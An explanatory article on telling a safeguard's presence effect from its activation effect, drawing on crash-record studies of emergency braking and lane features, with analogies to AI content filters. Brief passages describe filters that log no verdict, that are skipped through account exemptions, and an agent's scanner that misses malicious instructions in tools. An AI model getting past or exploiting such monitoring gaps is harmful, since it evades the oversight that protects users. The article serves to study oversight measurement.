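# Estimating how well a safeguard works when the records do not say whether it activated

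## What the records show and what they leave out

A safeguard is a feature meant to prevent harm, such as automatic emergency braking in a car or a classifier that blocks dangerous answers from an AI model. Once a safeguard is in service, researchers usually have to judge it from records kept for other purposes, such as police crash reports, insurance claims and server logs. From these records they can often tell that a car or an AI system had the safeguard, but seldom whether it was running when something went wrong. They may therefore be able to estimate the effect of having the safeguard, but not the effect of having it on.

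### A crash record and a request log

In an illustrative single-car crash in the United States, a 2021 sedan ran off the right side of a straight, wet road at night, where the speed limit was 55 miles per hour. The driver was wearing a lap and shoulder belt, and the air bag deployed. The fields for these details come from the Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-reported crashes that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes each year. The file also contains the vehicle identification number (VIN), a 17-character code that identifies each vehicle. Decoding it shows that lane departure warning was standard equipment on the sedan.

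Lane departure warning monitors the lane markings and alerts a driver who drifts across them without signaling. It is meant to prevent crashes caused by such drifting, but nothing in the crash record shows whether it was on. The driver may have turned it off months earlier because the beeping was annoying, the camera may have lost the markings under standing water, or the alert may have sounded while the driver was asleep.

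NHTSA's *Crash Report Sampling System Analytical User's Manual, 2016-2024* (2026) lists fields in the crash file for whether each occupant was using a seat belt and whether the traffic signal or sign at the scene was working properly, but none for the state of the car's own warning system. In 2019 NHTSA added fields for the level of driving automation present in the vehicle and the level engaged at the time of the crash, with separate codes for "present, not engaged" and "present, unknown if any engaged". Few states had a matching box on their crash forms, so coders mostly had to enter "Not Reported". NHTSA has since withdrawn the fields from the public files, back to 2019, and collects them only for internal use. They would not have helped with the sedan, because they covered systems that do part of the driving on a sustained basis, which a warning does not.

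Even a long-established field in the records can be missing much of its information. In 2020, more than 45 percent of the entries for police-reported alcohol involvement were coded as unknown or not reported.

A similar gap can arise in an AI system. Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot with a content filter, a separate program that checks each answer and blocks the dangerous ones. A user complains that the chatbot explained how to make a poisonous gas. The log entry for that request has a timestamp, the model version, a code for successful completion and the line "content filter: enabled", but no verdict from the filter. "Enabled" describes only a setting, so an engineer reading the entry cannot tell whether the filter checked the answer and passed it, timed out while the application sent the answer anyway, or never received the answer because this customer's account had an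 exemption.

### From presence to protection

A safeguard prevents harm only if four conditions are met. It must be present, meaning that the manufacturer built it into the car or the operator configured it in the AI system, whether or not it was running at the time. It must be active, meaning that it was on and running when the event occurred. It must then intervene by detecting the danger and responding, for example by braking, warning, blocking or rerouting. Finally, someone must let the intervention take effect.

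The importance of that last step depends on the design. According to *Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2024), a report from the engineering standards body SAE International, a lane departure warning only tells the driver that the car needs steering back into its lane and does not take control of the car. All the protection comes from the driver's response. Lane keeping assistance corrects the steering or brakes individual wheels, but the driver can steer against it. When a content filter blocks an answer, no further step is usually needed, though a moderator may release the answer afterwards.

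Bypass means that a safeguard was present but was switched off, overridden or skipped, so it could not protect. This can happen before the safeguard runs, as when a driver turns off a warning or an application skips a filter to save time. It can also happen after the safeguard intervenes, as when a driver overpowers a steering correction. An alert that fails to wake a sleeping driver is not a bypass, because the safeguard was active and intervened, but the intervention failed.

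The absence of an intervention is hard to interpret because an active safeguard does nothing both when there is no danger and when it misses one. SAE International's report covers only relatively straight roads and good weather. On a tight bend in snow, a warning that is on may have no visible lane markings to detect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on other software) whose security scanner checks its tools for malicious instructions and fails to catch some of them. When the scanner is active but misses an attack, a log of interventions would look the same as on a day with no attack.

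### Which records hold which links

No common record covers the whole chain. The table gives the usual position; individual companies and police forces may keep more.

| Record | Presence | Activation | Intervention | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police crash report | Sometimes, through the VIN | Rarely | Rarely, in the written narrative | Rarely |
| Manufacturer's build data | Yes, as the car left the factory | No | No | No |
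| Insurance claim | Sometimes, through the VIN | No | No | No |
| Configuration file | Yes | Only the intended setting | No | Standing exemptions, if the file lists them |
| Request log | Often | Only if each run of the safeguard leaves an entry | Only if the log keeps the verdict | Only if the log marks skipped checks |
| Incident report | Often | Depends on what the reporter could find out | Depends on what the reporter could find out | Depends on what the reporter could find out |

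The records may not even show whether a car had the safeguard. In the decoder that NHTSA applies to crash data, the entry for lane departure warning is Standard, Optional or Not Available. "Optional" means that some buyers of that model paid for the feature and others did not, so the entry does not show whether the crashed car had it. According to NHTSA's *Product Information Catalog and Vehicle Listing (vPIC) Analytical User's Manual, 2022* (2024), manufacturers submit the basic data, some of it voluntarily. For driver assistance features on model years from 2017, NHTSA's researchers fill gaps from owner's manuals and press releases. For privacy, the published decode file replaces the serial digits of the VIN with asterisks, so an outside researcher cannot use it to trace the particular car and check.

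The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool their data with NHTSA, has matched factory records to police reports by the full VIN. The factory records show which features each car had when it was built, but not what the driver did with them afterwards. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) notes that data on whether a feature was on at the time of the crash were unavailable.

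Insurance claims usually contain less detail than police reports about how a crash happened. But an insurer also knows how many insured cars of the same model had no claim, which gives a count of cars at risk to compare with the number of crashes.

A configuration file shows what the operator intended, which may differ from what the software did under load or after an update. A request log is more promising, since it can in principle hold a verdict for every request, including harmless ones. Ezell and colleagues point out that existing AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports and therefore usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. They recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs and make them available to investigators on request. Such a log could also show whether a safeguard ran, if the safeguard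 writes to it.

Even if crash records had a field for whether a safeguard activated, they would still omit the crashes it prevented. NHTSA's sample includes only police-reported crashes that caused property damage, injury or death. If a warning brings a drowsy driver back into the lane and no crash occurs, the sample does not record it. A search of crash files for interventions would therefore find mainly those that failed or that made a crash less severe without preventing it. To detect the prevented crashes, an analyst has to compare crash rates.

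### Two effects and how to measure them

The presence effect, D, is the proportional fall in harm from having the safeguard, averaged over the times it was on and the times it was off. The activation effect, E, is the proportional fall in harm when the safeguard is on, compared with the same situations without it.

Both definitions refer to something nobody can observe. Measuring D exactly would require running the same year of driving twice, with the same people on the same roads, once with the feature in their cars and once without it. In the run with the feature, drivers could switch it off whenever they liked. For E, the second run would remove the feature only during the stretches when it had been on in the first. Harm can mean crashes, injuries, deaths or dangerous answers that reach a user, and the size of either effect may depend on which of these the analyst counts.

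Analysts can't rerun the same events without the safeguard, so they compare groups that had it with groups that didn't. The standard measure is the rate ratio, the rate of harm with the safeguard divided by the rate without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and one minus the ratio gives the proportional fall in the rate of harm.

In an invented example, cars without lane departure warning have 200 road-departure crashes per billion miles, and similar cars with it have 180. The rate ratio is 180/200 = 0.90, so D = 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, or 10 percent. Records that show only whether a car has the warning can't take the estimate any further.

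Now suppose the equipped cars had also logged whether the warning was switched on. It was on for half their miles, and 80 of the 180 crashes happened in those 500 million miles. The other 100 happened in the 500 million miles with the warning off. The crash rate with the warning on is 160 per billion miles, compared with 200 per billion for cars without the feature, so the rate ratio is 0.80 and E is 20 percent. The estimate has doubled, although the cars and crashes are the same as before. The arithmetic is the same for a content filter, with requests in place of miles and harmful answers in place of crashes.

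The second calculation assumes that the miles driven with the warning on were no safer to begin with than the average mile, which may not be true in real driving. If a driver turns the warning off on narrow country roads, where it beeps constantly, it stays on for the easier miles, and some of the apparent 20 percent would be due to the easier roads.

This problem is called confounding. The groups being compared differ in something other than the safeguard, and that difference also changes the amount of harm. For example, if people who buy cars with lane departure warning are also more careful drivers, their cars will leave the road less often even if the warning does nothing. PARTS acknowledges that its data do not account for driving style or miles traveled.

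### Which decision needs which estimate

A regulator considering a mandate needs the presence effect under real use. A rule that requires lane departure warning in every new car would still let drivers turn it off, so the estimated benefit has to account for those who do. That estimate holds only while drivers' habits stay the same. If the rule also required the warning to come back on at every start, people would probably drive with it on more often, and a presence effect from older cars would be out of date. The regulator would then also need the activation effect and an estimate of how use would change. An insurer setting a discount is in much the same position, since it can use the VIN to check whether a car has the feature but not whether the driver keeps it on.

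An engineer deciding whether to improve the warning wants to know the activation effect, because a low presence effect could come from a poor detector or from a good one that drivers dislike, and these problems have different remedies. A driver deciding whether to leave the warning on also wants to know the activation effect, ideally for roads like their own. The same distinction applies to AI systems. A company deciding whether to license a filter for products whose teams are free to disable it needs D. A team that wants to skip the filter on slow requests needs E for those requests.

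Neither estimate is enough to explain an individual case. Someone investigating the sedan or the answer about poisonous gas has to know what state the safeguard was in during that event, and an average over other events can only make one explanation more likely than another.

Confusing the activation effect with the presence effect can lead to bad decisions. With the invented figures, an engineer who mistook the 10 percent presence effect for the activation effect might abandon a warning that prevents one crash in five while it is on. A regulator who mistook the 20 percent activation effect for the presence effect would expect the mandate to prevent twice as many crashes as it actually would.

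## Estimating the effect of a feature's presence from crash records

Calculating a crash rate requires a count of crashes and a measure of how much the cars were driven. Police files supply the count, but they omit cars that did not crash and seldom give the mileage of those that did. Quasi-induced exposure instead uses crashes that the feature cannot affect as a stand-in for the amount of driving. PARTS uses this method for its main estimates.

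### From four counts to one percentage

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a car's sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted. To estimate its effect, an analyst first picks the crashes it should prevent, those where the car runs into the back of another vehicle. The analyst then picks control crashes it should not affect. The standard choice is crashes where another vehicle hits the car from behind. A driver waiting at a red light can do little about a car approaching from the rear, and cars that spend more time in traffic should be hit this way more often.

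PARTS distinguishes the striking car from the struck car by the point of first contact, which many police forms record as a position on a clock face. Contact at 11, 12 or 1 o'clock means the front of the car hit something, and contact at 5, 6 or 7 means something hit the rear. The analysis excludes cars that were parked or reversing and keeps only crashes between two vehicles.

The analyst now has four counts. In this invented case, the cars differ only in whether they have emergency braking:

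| | Striking crashes | Struck crashes | Striking per struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipped cars | 600 | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| Unequipped cars | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1.2 |

The odds ratio is the first ratio divided by the second, 0.6/1.2 = 0.50. The estimated reduction is one minus the odds ratio, here 50 percent.

Equipped and unequipped cars need not have driven the same distance. Suppose equipped cars covered M miles and unequipped cars N miles. Without the feature, a car has s striking crashes and c struck crashes per mile, and the feature cuts striking crashes by the fraction D. Equipped cars then have M × s × (1 − D) striking crashes and M × c struck crashes, while unequipped cars have N × s and N × c. M, N, s and c all cancel in the odds ratio, leaving 1 − D.

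The cancellation assumes that the feature does not change c, the rate at which other vehicles hit the car from behind. It also assumes that s, the rate per mile at which the car hits other vehicles, would be the same in both groups if the equipped cars lacked the feature.

The second assumption rarely holds in raw data, so analysts use logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the odds of one outcome over another. Each crash-involved car is one observation, and the outcome is whether it was in a striking crash or a control crash:

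log(odds of striking) = b0 + b1 × equipped + b2 × covariate 2 + b3 × covariate 3 + …

"Equipped" equals 1 for cars with the feature and 0 for the rest. A covariate is any other recorded characteristic, such as the driver's age. With the four counts above and no covariates, b0 is log(1.2), or about 0.18, and b1 is log(0.5), or about −0.69. Raising e to the power of b1 gives the odds ratio, 0.50. When the model includes covariates, b1 is the log of the odds ratio between equipped and unequipped cars with the same covariate values.

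Driver age can distort a raw comparison of cars with and without emergency braking. In PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), an August report on driving conditions, drivers aged 14 to 24 accounted for 24.3 percent of striking crashes but only 11.7 percent of control crashes. In the control crashes, 34.3 percent of their cars had emergency braking, compared with 44.5 percent of cars with drivers aged 75 or over. Some of the difference between younger and older drivers would therefore appear in a raw comparison as an effect of emergency braking. The published counts give an unadjusted reduction of about 57 percent, while PARTS's adjusted estimate, from a slightly different sample, is 49 percent.

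### The PARTS estimates

That adjusted figure comes from PARTS's November 2025 study of injury crashes. Nine carmakers supplied build records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, covering 168 models. PARTS matched these records to police reports from 16 states for 2016 to 2023 and found 7.7 million vehicles that had been in crashes, 2.1 million of them in crashes relevant to the features under study. The covariates included the driver's age and sex, alcohol or drugs, distraction, weather, light, road surface, speed limit, state and model year.

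The table gives the estimated percentage reduction in each kind of crash, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The estimates for lane features cover crashes in which a single car left the road. PARTS excluded sideswipes because it could not tell which of the two cars had left its lane first. Lane centering, unlike lane keeping, steers continuously to hold the car in the middle of its lane.

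| Feature | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, front-to-rear | 49.1 (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3 (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8 (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | 8.5 (3.6 to 13.2), injury crashes only | 7.9 (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0 (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane departure warning alone | 2 (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5 (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
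| Warning and lane keeping | 5.3 (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2 (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering | 4.4 (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6 (4.9 to 15.9) | 12 (0.9 to 21.2) |

The interval for emergency braking is just over one percentage point wide because the study had more than 580,000 striking crashes. The interval reflects only sampling error, the variation from drawing a different set of crashes. If the control crashes are a poor stand-in for driving, or if buyers of equipped cars drive differently, the estimate will be biased, and more data will narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

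The injury columns also combine crashes prevented with crashes made milder, and PARTS could not separate the two. A car that brakes late may still hit the vehicle in front, but slowly enough to cause a bruise instead of a broken spine. That crash is then not counted in the "fatal or serious" column but is still counted in "all crashes". PARTS used control crashes of every severity in all three columns because they serve only to represent how much the cars were on the road.

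The study had no data on whether drivers used their driver assistance features, so all these figures estimate the effect of a feature's presence. PARTS expects usage to have affected the lane results in particular, since earlier research found that drivers use lane keeping less than the other features.

### Newer cars and dearer trims

Emergency braking appears to have improved. In the November study's results section, the estimated reduction in all front-to-rear striking crashes rises from 45.5 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6 percent for 2021 to 2023, a statistically significant change. (The executive summary gives 44 and 53 percent.) For fatal or serious crashes, the estimate rises from 36.1 to 44.3 percent, but the intervals are too wide to rule out chance.

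The effect of emergency braking is hard to isolate because cars were also changing in other ways. Newer vehicles tend to have fewer crashes overall, and they are also more likely to have emergency braking. A model can separate the effect of the feature from the effect of being newer while cars with and without it are both common within a model year. About half of the crash-involved cars from model year 2019 still lacked the feature, but unequipped cars became scarce in later model years.

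PARTS measured how the log odds of a striking crash changed with each model year from 2015 to 2019, using only unequipped cars. Emergency braking could not have caused that trend, because none of these cars had it. PARTS then extended the trend to model years from 2020. It compared equipped cars from those years with unequipped cars from 2019 and subtracted the change the trend predicted for the years in between.

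Suppose that 2022 cars with the feature have log odds 0.80 lower than unequipped 2019 cars, which would mean a reduction of 55 percent. If the log odds for unequipped cars had been falling by 0.02 per model year, three years of that trend account for 0.06. The remaining 0.74 corresponds to a reduction of 52 percent. But if newer cars had begun improving twice as fast after 2019 for other reasons, the right subtraction would be 0.12 and the reduction 49 percent. (These figures are invented.)

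The estimate for 2021 to 2023 depends entirely on this extrapolation, because the model includes no unequipped cars from those years. Some of the rise from 45.5 to 51.6 percent could therefore reflect other improvements in new cars. The 45.5 percent estimate for 2015 to 2017 doesn't have this weakness, because it compares cars of the same model year.

Cars of the same model year can still differ in equipment level, or trim. Carmakers often put a new safety feature on the expensive version of a model first. That version may also have better headlights, and its buyers may be older, richer or more cautious. PARTS adjusted for the size and type of vehicle and for whether it was a fleet sale, but its listed covariates do not include trim or income.

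Using struck-from-behind crashes as controls doesn't correct for differences in how carefully people drive. A careful driver who keeps a long following distance will hit fewer cars but be hit from behind about as often as anyone else, so that driver's ratio of striking to struck crashes is low with or without emergency braking. If careful people are more likely to buy the feature, quasi-induced exposure overestimates its effect, because some of the reduction in crashes comes from their caution. If the buyers are people who hope that the car will make up for their inattention, the method underestimates the effect.

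### How well the control crash holds up

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tested the use of control crashes as a substitute for mileage. The nine carmakers supplied odometer readings, collected at dealer visits or transmitted by the cars, for 8.6 million small SUVs and pickups from model years 2018 to 2023. The analysts used these readings to calculate crash rates, then compared the results with those from quasi-induced exposure for the same models and covariates.

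For emergency braking, the two methods nearly agreed. The estimated reduction in striking crashes was 50 percent (47 to 53) using crashes per mile and 48 percent (44 to 51) using quasi-induced exposure. The central estimates for lane systems were also close, at 13 and 15 percent, but the mileage estimate's interval, −25 to 40 percent, is too wide to confirm much. The sample contained only 773 road-departure crashes by unequipped vehicles.

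PARTS also used mileage to test the control crash. Equipped cars were hit from behind 6 percent less often per mile than unequipped cars (interval 1 to 10 percent), whereas the method assumes no difference. An analysis that treated each vehicle separately gave a wider interval, from −3 to 14 percent, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, quasi-induced exposure slightly underestimates the benefit. In the invented table, a 6 percent fall would lower the number of equipped cars hit from behind from 1,000 to 940, and the estimated reduction would drop from 50 to about 47 percent.

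The method can also err in the opposite direction. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of self-driving vehicles with human drivers, points out that other vehicles may run into a vehicle more often if it brakes abruptly. It would then have more control crashes per mile, and the method would overstate the reduction in crashes where it hits other vehicles. If the invented table had 1,100 struck crashes, a true reduction of 50 percent would appear as 55 percent.

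The paper found no sign of this in how often vehicles were stationary when hit from behind, 52 percent of the time for self-driving vehicles and 65 percent for human drivers. This is only weakly reassuring, because a car hit partway through a hard stop is still moving. PARTS's direct measurement is stronger evidence about ordinary emergency braking, and it does not show the increase that abrupt braking would produce.

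The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence against confounding. The mileage records did not include the driver's age or sex, or the kind of road, and a cautious driver has fewer striking crashes both per mile and per struck crash. Both methods could therefore overstate the benefit by the same amount and still agree. The test does support using struck crashes as a measure of driving when studying emergency braking.

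That support applies less well to cars leaving rural roads. A rear-end crash requires other traffic, but a driver can run off an empty road at night. In the counts from PARTS's August 2026 report, about 25 percent of road-departure crashes happened in the dark on unlit roads, compared with under 3 percent of control crashes. Two-lane roads accounted for 62.8 percent of road departures and 31.0 percent of control crashes.

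Suppose two groups of cars have the same number of struck crashes, but the equipped group does 5 percent less driving on dark rural roads because more of its owners live in suburbs. If nearly all road departures happen on those roads, the equipped group will have about 5 percent fewer of them even if lane keeping does nothing. That error would hardly matter for emergency braking, but it equals the whole estimated effect of warning with lane keeping. Adjusting for light and speed limit removes some of the error because the model then compares crashes in similar conditions, but it can't remove differences that the police form doesn't record, such as how winding the road was or how well the driver knew it. The lane estimates are therefore much less reliable than their narrow intervals suggest.

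Fatal crashes raise a similar doubt. They often involve high speed or a drunk driver, and a count of mostly minor rear-end crashes may be a poor measure of how much each group drives that way. When PARTS tried to analyze deaths alone, the model was unstable, partly because there were few deaths. PARTS also cites earlier research suggesting that the method's assumptions may fail for fatal crashes. It plans to use a national file of fatal crashes with a different measure of exposure.

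### Insurance claims and trim-level comparisons

Insurers can count claims per insured vehicle year (one car covered for one year), so they don't need control crashes. But this measure doesn't show how far each car traveled, and the claims insurers count usually include more than the crashes a particular feature addresses.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports a study by its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, of Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. The study compared six bundles of features. The simplest, which contained only front emergency braking with its collision warning, was associated with 13 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles or property. The most comprehensive, which added pedestrian detection, lane features and automatic braking in reverse, was associated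 with 39 percent fewer.

The extra features may not account for all of the difference between 13 and 39 percent, because the larger bundles also came on newer cars and contained better versions of the braking in the small bundle. Braking in reverse probably contributed a good deal, since most insurance claims are for low-speed parking-lot collisions. These collisions are also one reason that the claim reductions for front emergency braking are far below PARTS's 49 percent, since front braking doesn't help when a driver backs into a pole.

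The economists Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) addressed the problem of trim more directly in *AI at the Wheel*. They studied every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018, including those that never crashed. They identified each vehicle's trim from its VIN and sorted the vehicles into 6,268 types, each a combination of model year, make, model and trim. For each type, they determined whether a driver assistance system was available. They treated the systems as one package, which could include emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning and blind-spot features.

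The paper's example is the Acura MDX, an SUV. Its top trim gained the package in model year 2015 and its middle trim in 2018, while its lowest trim never had it during the study. Researchers can compare the change in accidents between the 2014 and 2015 versions of the top trim with the same change in the middle trim. If every 2015 MDX had better tires, the improvement would affect both trims and cancel out. If top-trim buyers are always more careful, that difference also cancels out because it was already present in 2014.

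The model makes this comparison across all the vehicles at once, using Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. It includes two sets of fixed effects, which are terms that account for whatever the members of a group have in common. One set has a term for each combination of make, model, trim and calendar year, and the other has a term for each combination of make, model, model year and calendar year.

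In this comparison, vehicles for which the package was available had 14 percent fewer single-vehicle accidents and 11 percent fewer accidents involving other vehicles. They also had about a third fewer fatal single-vehicle accidents. The estimated difference in fatal accidents involving other vehicles was close to zero, but the interval ranged from 22 percent fewer to 28 percent more.

These figures replace much larger estimates from an earlier draft, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2024), which reported that the systems cut all accidents by over 50 percent and fatal accidents by nearly two-thirds. The draft model had fixed effects for trim and calendar year but none for model year, so it could have credited the systems with other advantages of newer cars. The published paper differs in other ways too, so the handling of model year may not explain the whole drop. But the revision shows how much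 an estimate can depend on how a study handles vehicle age, and the 50 percent figure should no longer count as evidence.

The fixed effects in the published design can't separate the driver assistance package from new headlights if a model's top trim gained both in the same year. The estimate would also be too high if careful drivers moved to the top trim because it now had the package. Maheshri and colleagues used marketing data on more than 200,000 vehicle owners and found mostly small changes in who bought a trim when the package was added. They also found no sign that owners drove much less, which could have explained the fall in accidents. Neither check measures caution directly, but together they make a large bias from changing buyers less likely.

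A reduction of 11 to 14 percent in all accidents is consistent with PARTS's 49 percent for one type of crash. If a quarter of a car's accidents involve running into the vehicle ahead, a feature that halved those and did nothing else would cut the total by 12.5 percent. The Texas data also end in 2018, before the newer systems in the PARTS sample. In addition, "available" includes vehicles whose buyers declined the package when it was optional. The authors think that few did, but any such vehicles would reduce the estimated effect.

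Studies of emergency braking get similar results when they measure similar outcomes. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (Anowar, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier evaluations, including a 2017 study by Jessica Cicchino that used Poisson regression on police reports from 22 states. In that study, vehicles with both collision warning and automatic braking had 50 percent fewer front-to-rear striking crashes. Together with the mileage study, this makes it unlikely that the choice of control crash produced the PARTS figure, though buyers' caution could still affect all of these results.

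Estimates for lane departure warning vary much more. A 2018 study by Cicchino found 18 percent fewer crashes of the relevant types before adjustment and 11 percent fewer after. A Swedish study that used induced exposure found 30 percent fewer head-on and single-vehicle injury crashes, with a lower limit of 6 percent. PARTS found a 2 percent reduction. The studies counted different crashes on different roads, and the share of drivers who kept the warning on would also have differed.

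### Where equipped cars still crash

In its August 2026 report, PARTS looked for conditions in which equipped cars appear more often than expected among the crashes that their features should prevent. It modeled whether a crashed car had the feature, using conditions such as driver age, light and road surface, and compared the share of equipped cars in relevant crashes with the share in control crashes. The analysis of emergency braking used about 495,000 striking crashes.

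Equipped cars were overrepresented among older drivers, on curves and on winter roads. On dry roads, 20.6 percent of the striking cars had emergency braking, compared with 38.2 percent of the cars in control crashes. On snow or slush, the shares were 27.7 and 33.8 percent. Converting these shares into odds ratios gives an unadjusted reduction of about 58 percent on dry roads and 25 percent on snow or slush. Neither is a reliable estimate of the effect, because the calculation ignores every other difference between the drivers and cars, but the gap between them is large enough to help engineers decide which conditions to investigate.

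The age pattern has firmer support. PARTS compares it with estimates from its main effectiveness study of January 2025, which used quasi-induced exposure with adjustment. In that study, emergency braking reduced striking crashes by 52.3 percent for drivers under 25 and 35.3 percent for those aged 75 or over. PARTS suggests that older drivers may more often face situations that the system handles badly, such as another car cutting in ahead, but it had no data to test this.

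Some of the other findings are harder to use. About 25 percent of the cars that hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle had pedestrian braking, but the share was 29.3 percent when that person was aged 15 to 19. Teenagers may step out too suddenly for the sensors. They may also spend more time near newer cars, but the control crashes can't be used to check this, because a rear-end crash between two cars involves no pedestrian whose age could be compared. Cars with the full set of lane features were overrepresented in road departures on roads with three lanes or with five or more. PARTS found this somewhat counterintuitive, since many of these roads are highways, where carmakers intend the features to be used.

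PARTS describes all these results as associations and says it did not examine effectiveness directly. Without activation data, it also could not tell whether a car in a snowy-road crash had braked in time but its tires slid, or whether snow had covered the sensor and shut the system down.

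## How unrecorded activation distorts the estimate

A presence effect is usually smaller than the activation effect because it includes periods when the feature was off. Analysts who have activation data can make a different mistake by directly comparing driving with the feature on to driving with it off, since people seldom drive in the same places or in the same way in both cases.

### Dilution

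Suppose a group of cars would have 100 road-departure crashes in a year without lane keeping. With lane keeping installed, drivers have it on when 50 of those crashes would have happened, and it prevents 40 percent of them. That leaves 30 crashes with the feature on and 50 with it off. The total falls from 100 to 80, so a feature that prevents 40 percent of crashes when it is on (the activation effect) appears to prevent only 20 percent when all cars that have it are counted (the presence effect).

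More generally, let H be the number of crashes expected without the feature, and let p be the share of them that would fall in periods when it is on. The feature prevents a fraction E of those pH crashes, leaving pH × (1 − E). The other (1 − p) × H crashes still happen. The total is H × (1 − pE), so D = pE.

The share p is the risk-weighted use of the feature. It can differ greatly from the rate of use, which is the share of driving done with the feature on. A driver who uses lane keeping on straight highways and turns it off on winding back roads might have it on for 80 percent of miles, but those miles might account for only 40 percent of the risk of leaving the road.

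Comparing two products by their presence effects can therefore rank the one that works less well when on above the other. If one carmaker's lane keeping has an E of 0.2 and is on for 90 percent of the risk, D is 18 percent. If a rival system has an E of 0.4 but is on for 30 percent of the risk, D is 12 percent.

Small design choices can affect how much people use a safeguard. On the Nissan Rogue, a small SUV, drivers had to turn lane keeping on again for every trip. In *Convenience or safety system?*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Cicchino (2024) thinks this probably affected both how much drivers used lane keeping and how well it worked in practice.

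Dilution also makes an effect harder to detect. Halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of crashes a study needs to distinguish it from zero. A feature that drivers often switch off may therefore look useless in a study that would have been large enough to detect its effect if they had left it on.

The formula holds only if having the feature changes nothing while it is off. If drivers get used to lane keeping and pay less attention even on trips without it, crashes in the off periods will rise and D will be lower than pE. Forcing the feature on would also not necessarily raise D in proportion, because E describes the periods when drivers use the feature now, and the feature may work less well on the winding roads where they turn it off.

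### Selective use

In an invented example, two groups of drivers each cover 100 million miles in cars with the same feature, which prevents 40 percent of relevant crashes while it is on. The careful group keeps it on and would have 1 relevant crash per million miles without it. The careless group switches it off and has 3 per million.

| | Miles (millions) | Crashes without the feature | Crashes with the feature in the car |
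|---|---|---|---|
| Careful drivers, feature on | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Careless drivers, feature off | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Both groups | 200 | 400 | 360 |

An analyst who compares these cars with unequipped cars driven by the same mix of people finds 360 crashes instead of 400, a reduction of 10 percent. That is the correct presence effect, but it would be wrong to read it as the benefit of having the feature on, which is 40 percent. The presence effect is smaller than the mileage suggests because the feature is on for half the miles, but the careful drivers account for only 100 of the 400 expected crashes. So p is 0.25, and D is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10.

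Now suppose the cars log whether the feature is on, and the analyst compares on with off among the equipped cars. The crash rates are 0.6 and 3 per million miles, an apparent reduction of 80 percent, which is twice the true activation effect. The ratio of the two rates is 0.2, which combines the feature's real effect (a ratio of 0.6) with the difference between careful and careless drivers (a ratio of one third). A feature that did nothing would still appear to prevent 67 percent of crashes. One that raised the careful drivers' crash rate by half would appear to prevent 50 percent.

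Comparing the crash rate when the feature is on to the rate across all miles driven by unequipped cars doesn't solve the problem either. Unequipped cars average 2 crashes per million miles, so the feature appears to reduce crashes by 70 percent.

Presence affects activation, because a driver can only switch on a feature that the car has. Activation affects crashes, and E is the size of that effect. Caution affects both activation and crashes, since careful drivers keep the feature on and would crash less even without it. Comparing crashes with the feature on and off therefore combines the effect of activation with the effect of caution.

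In the example, careful and careless drivers are equally common in equipped and unequipped cars, so no arrow connects caution with presence, and the comparison by presence is free of this bias. If careful people are more likely to buy the feature, an arrow also runs from caution to presence, and the estimated effect of presence is biased too.

Measuring each driver's caution would not fix the on-off comparison in this case. An analyst would want to compare careful drivers who had the feature on with careful drivers who had it off, but no careful driver turned it off. In practice, a few careful drivers do switch a feature off, but they may have unusual reasons for doing so.

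Selective use can also make a good safeguard look harmful. If only the careless drivers kept the feature on, they would have 1.8 crashes per million miles, compared with 1 for the careful drivers without it, so the feature would appear to raise the crash rate by 80 percent. A company that lets trusted customers skip its content filter could create the same pattern, because the customers whose requests are still filtered may be the most likely to ask for something dangerous.

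### What an activation record leaves unresolved

Differences between roads, as well as between drivers, can distort the estimate, because the same driver may use a feature on some roads and not on others. Cicchino reports that in 2021 interstate highways carried 26 percent of the miles driven in the United States but had only 10 percent of the crashes. If a system had no effect on crashes, and drivers used it for every interstate mile and nowhere else, the logged crash rate per mile would still be about 68 percent lower with the system on than off.

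Tesla has published crash rates for its cars with and without Autopilot, its system for steering and controlling speed. Cicchino cites a 2024 analysis in which Goodall adjusted those rates for the amount of freeway driving and found a smaller gap than Tesla had reported. Adjusting for road type still leaves differences within each type. For example, drivers use such systems less on sharper curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road.

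A driver who switches a system off just before a crash can also distort the estimate. On seeing trouble ahead, the driver may grab the wheel, which disengages the steering system a few seconds before impact. A record of the system's state at impact would then show "off", and the crash would count against manual driving. NHTSA's review of individual crashes, described in the closing report of its Tesla investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2017), included those within 15 seconds of the car leaving Autopilot mode.

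A record of interventions is even harder to use than a record of activation, because safeguards intervene at dangerous moments. Cars will crash far more often in the seconds after emergency braking engages than in ordinary driving, even if the braking prevents most collisions. Likewise, the chatbot accounts with the most blocked answers may also receive the most harmful answers, because their users ask for harmful content most often.

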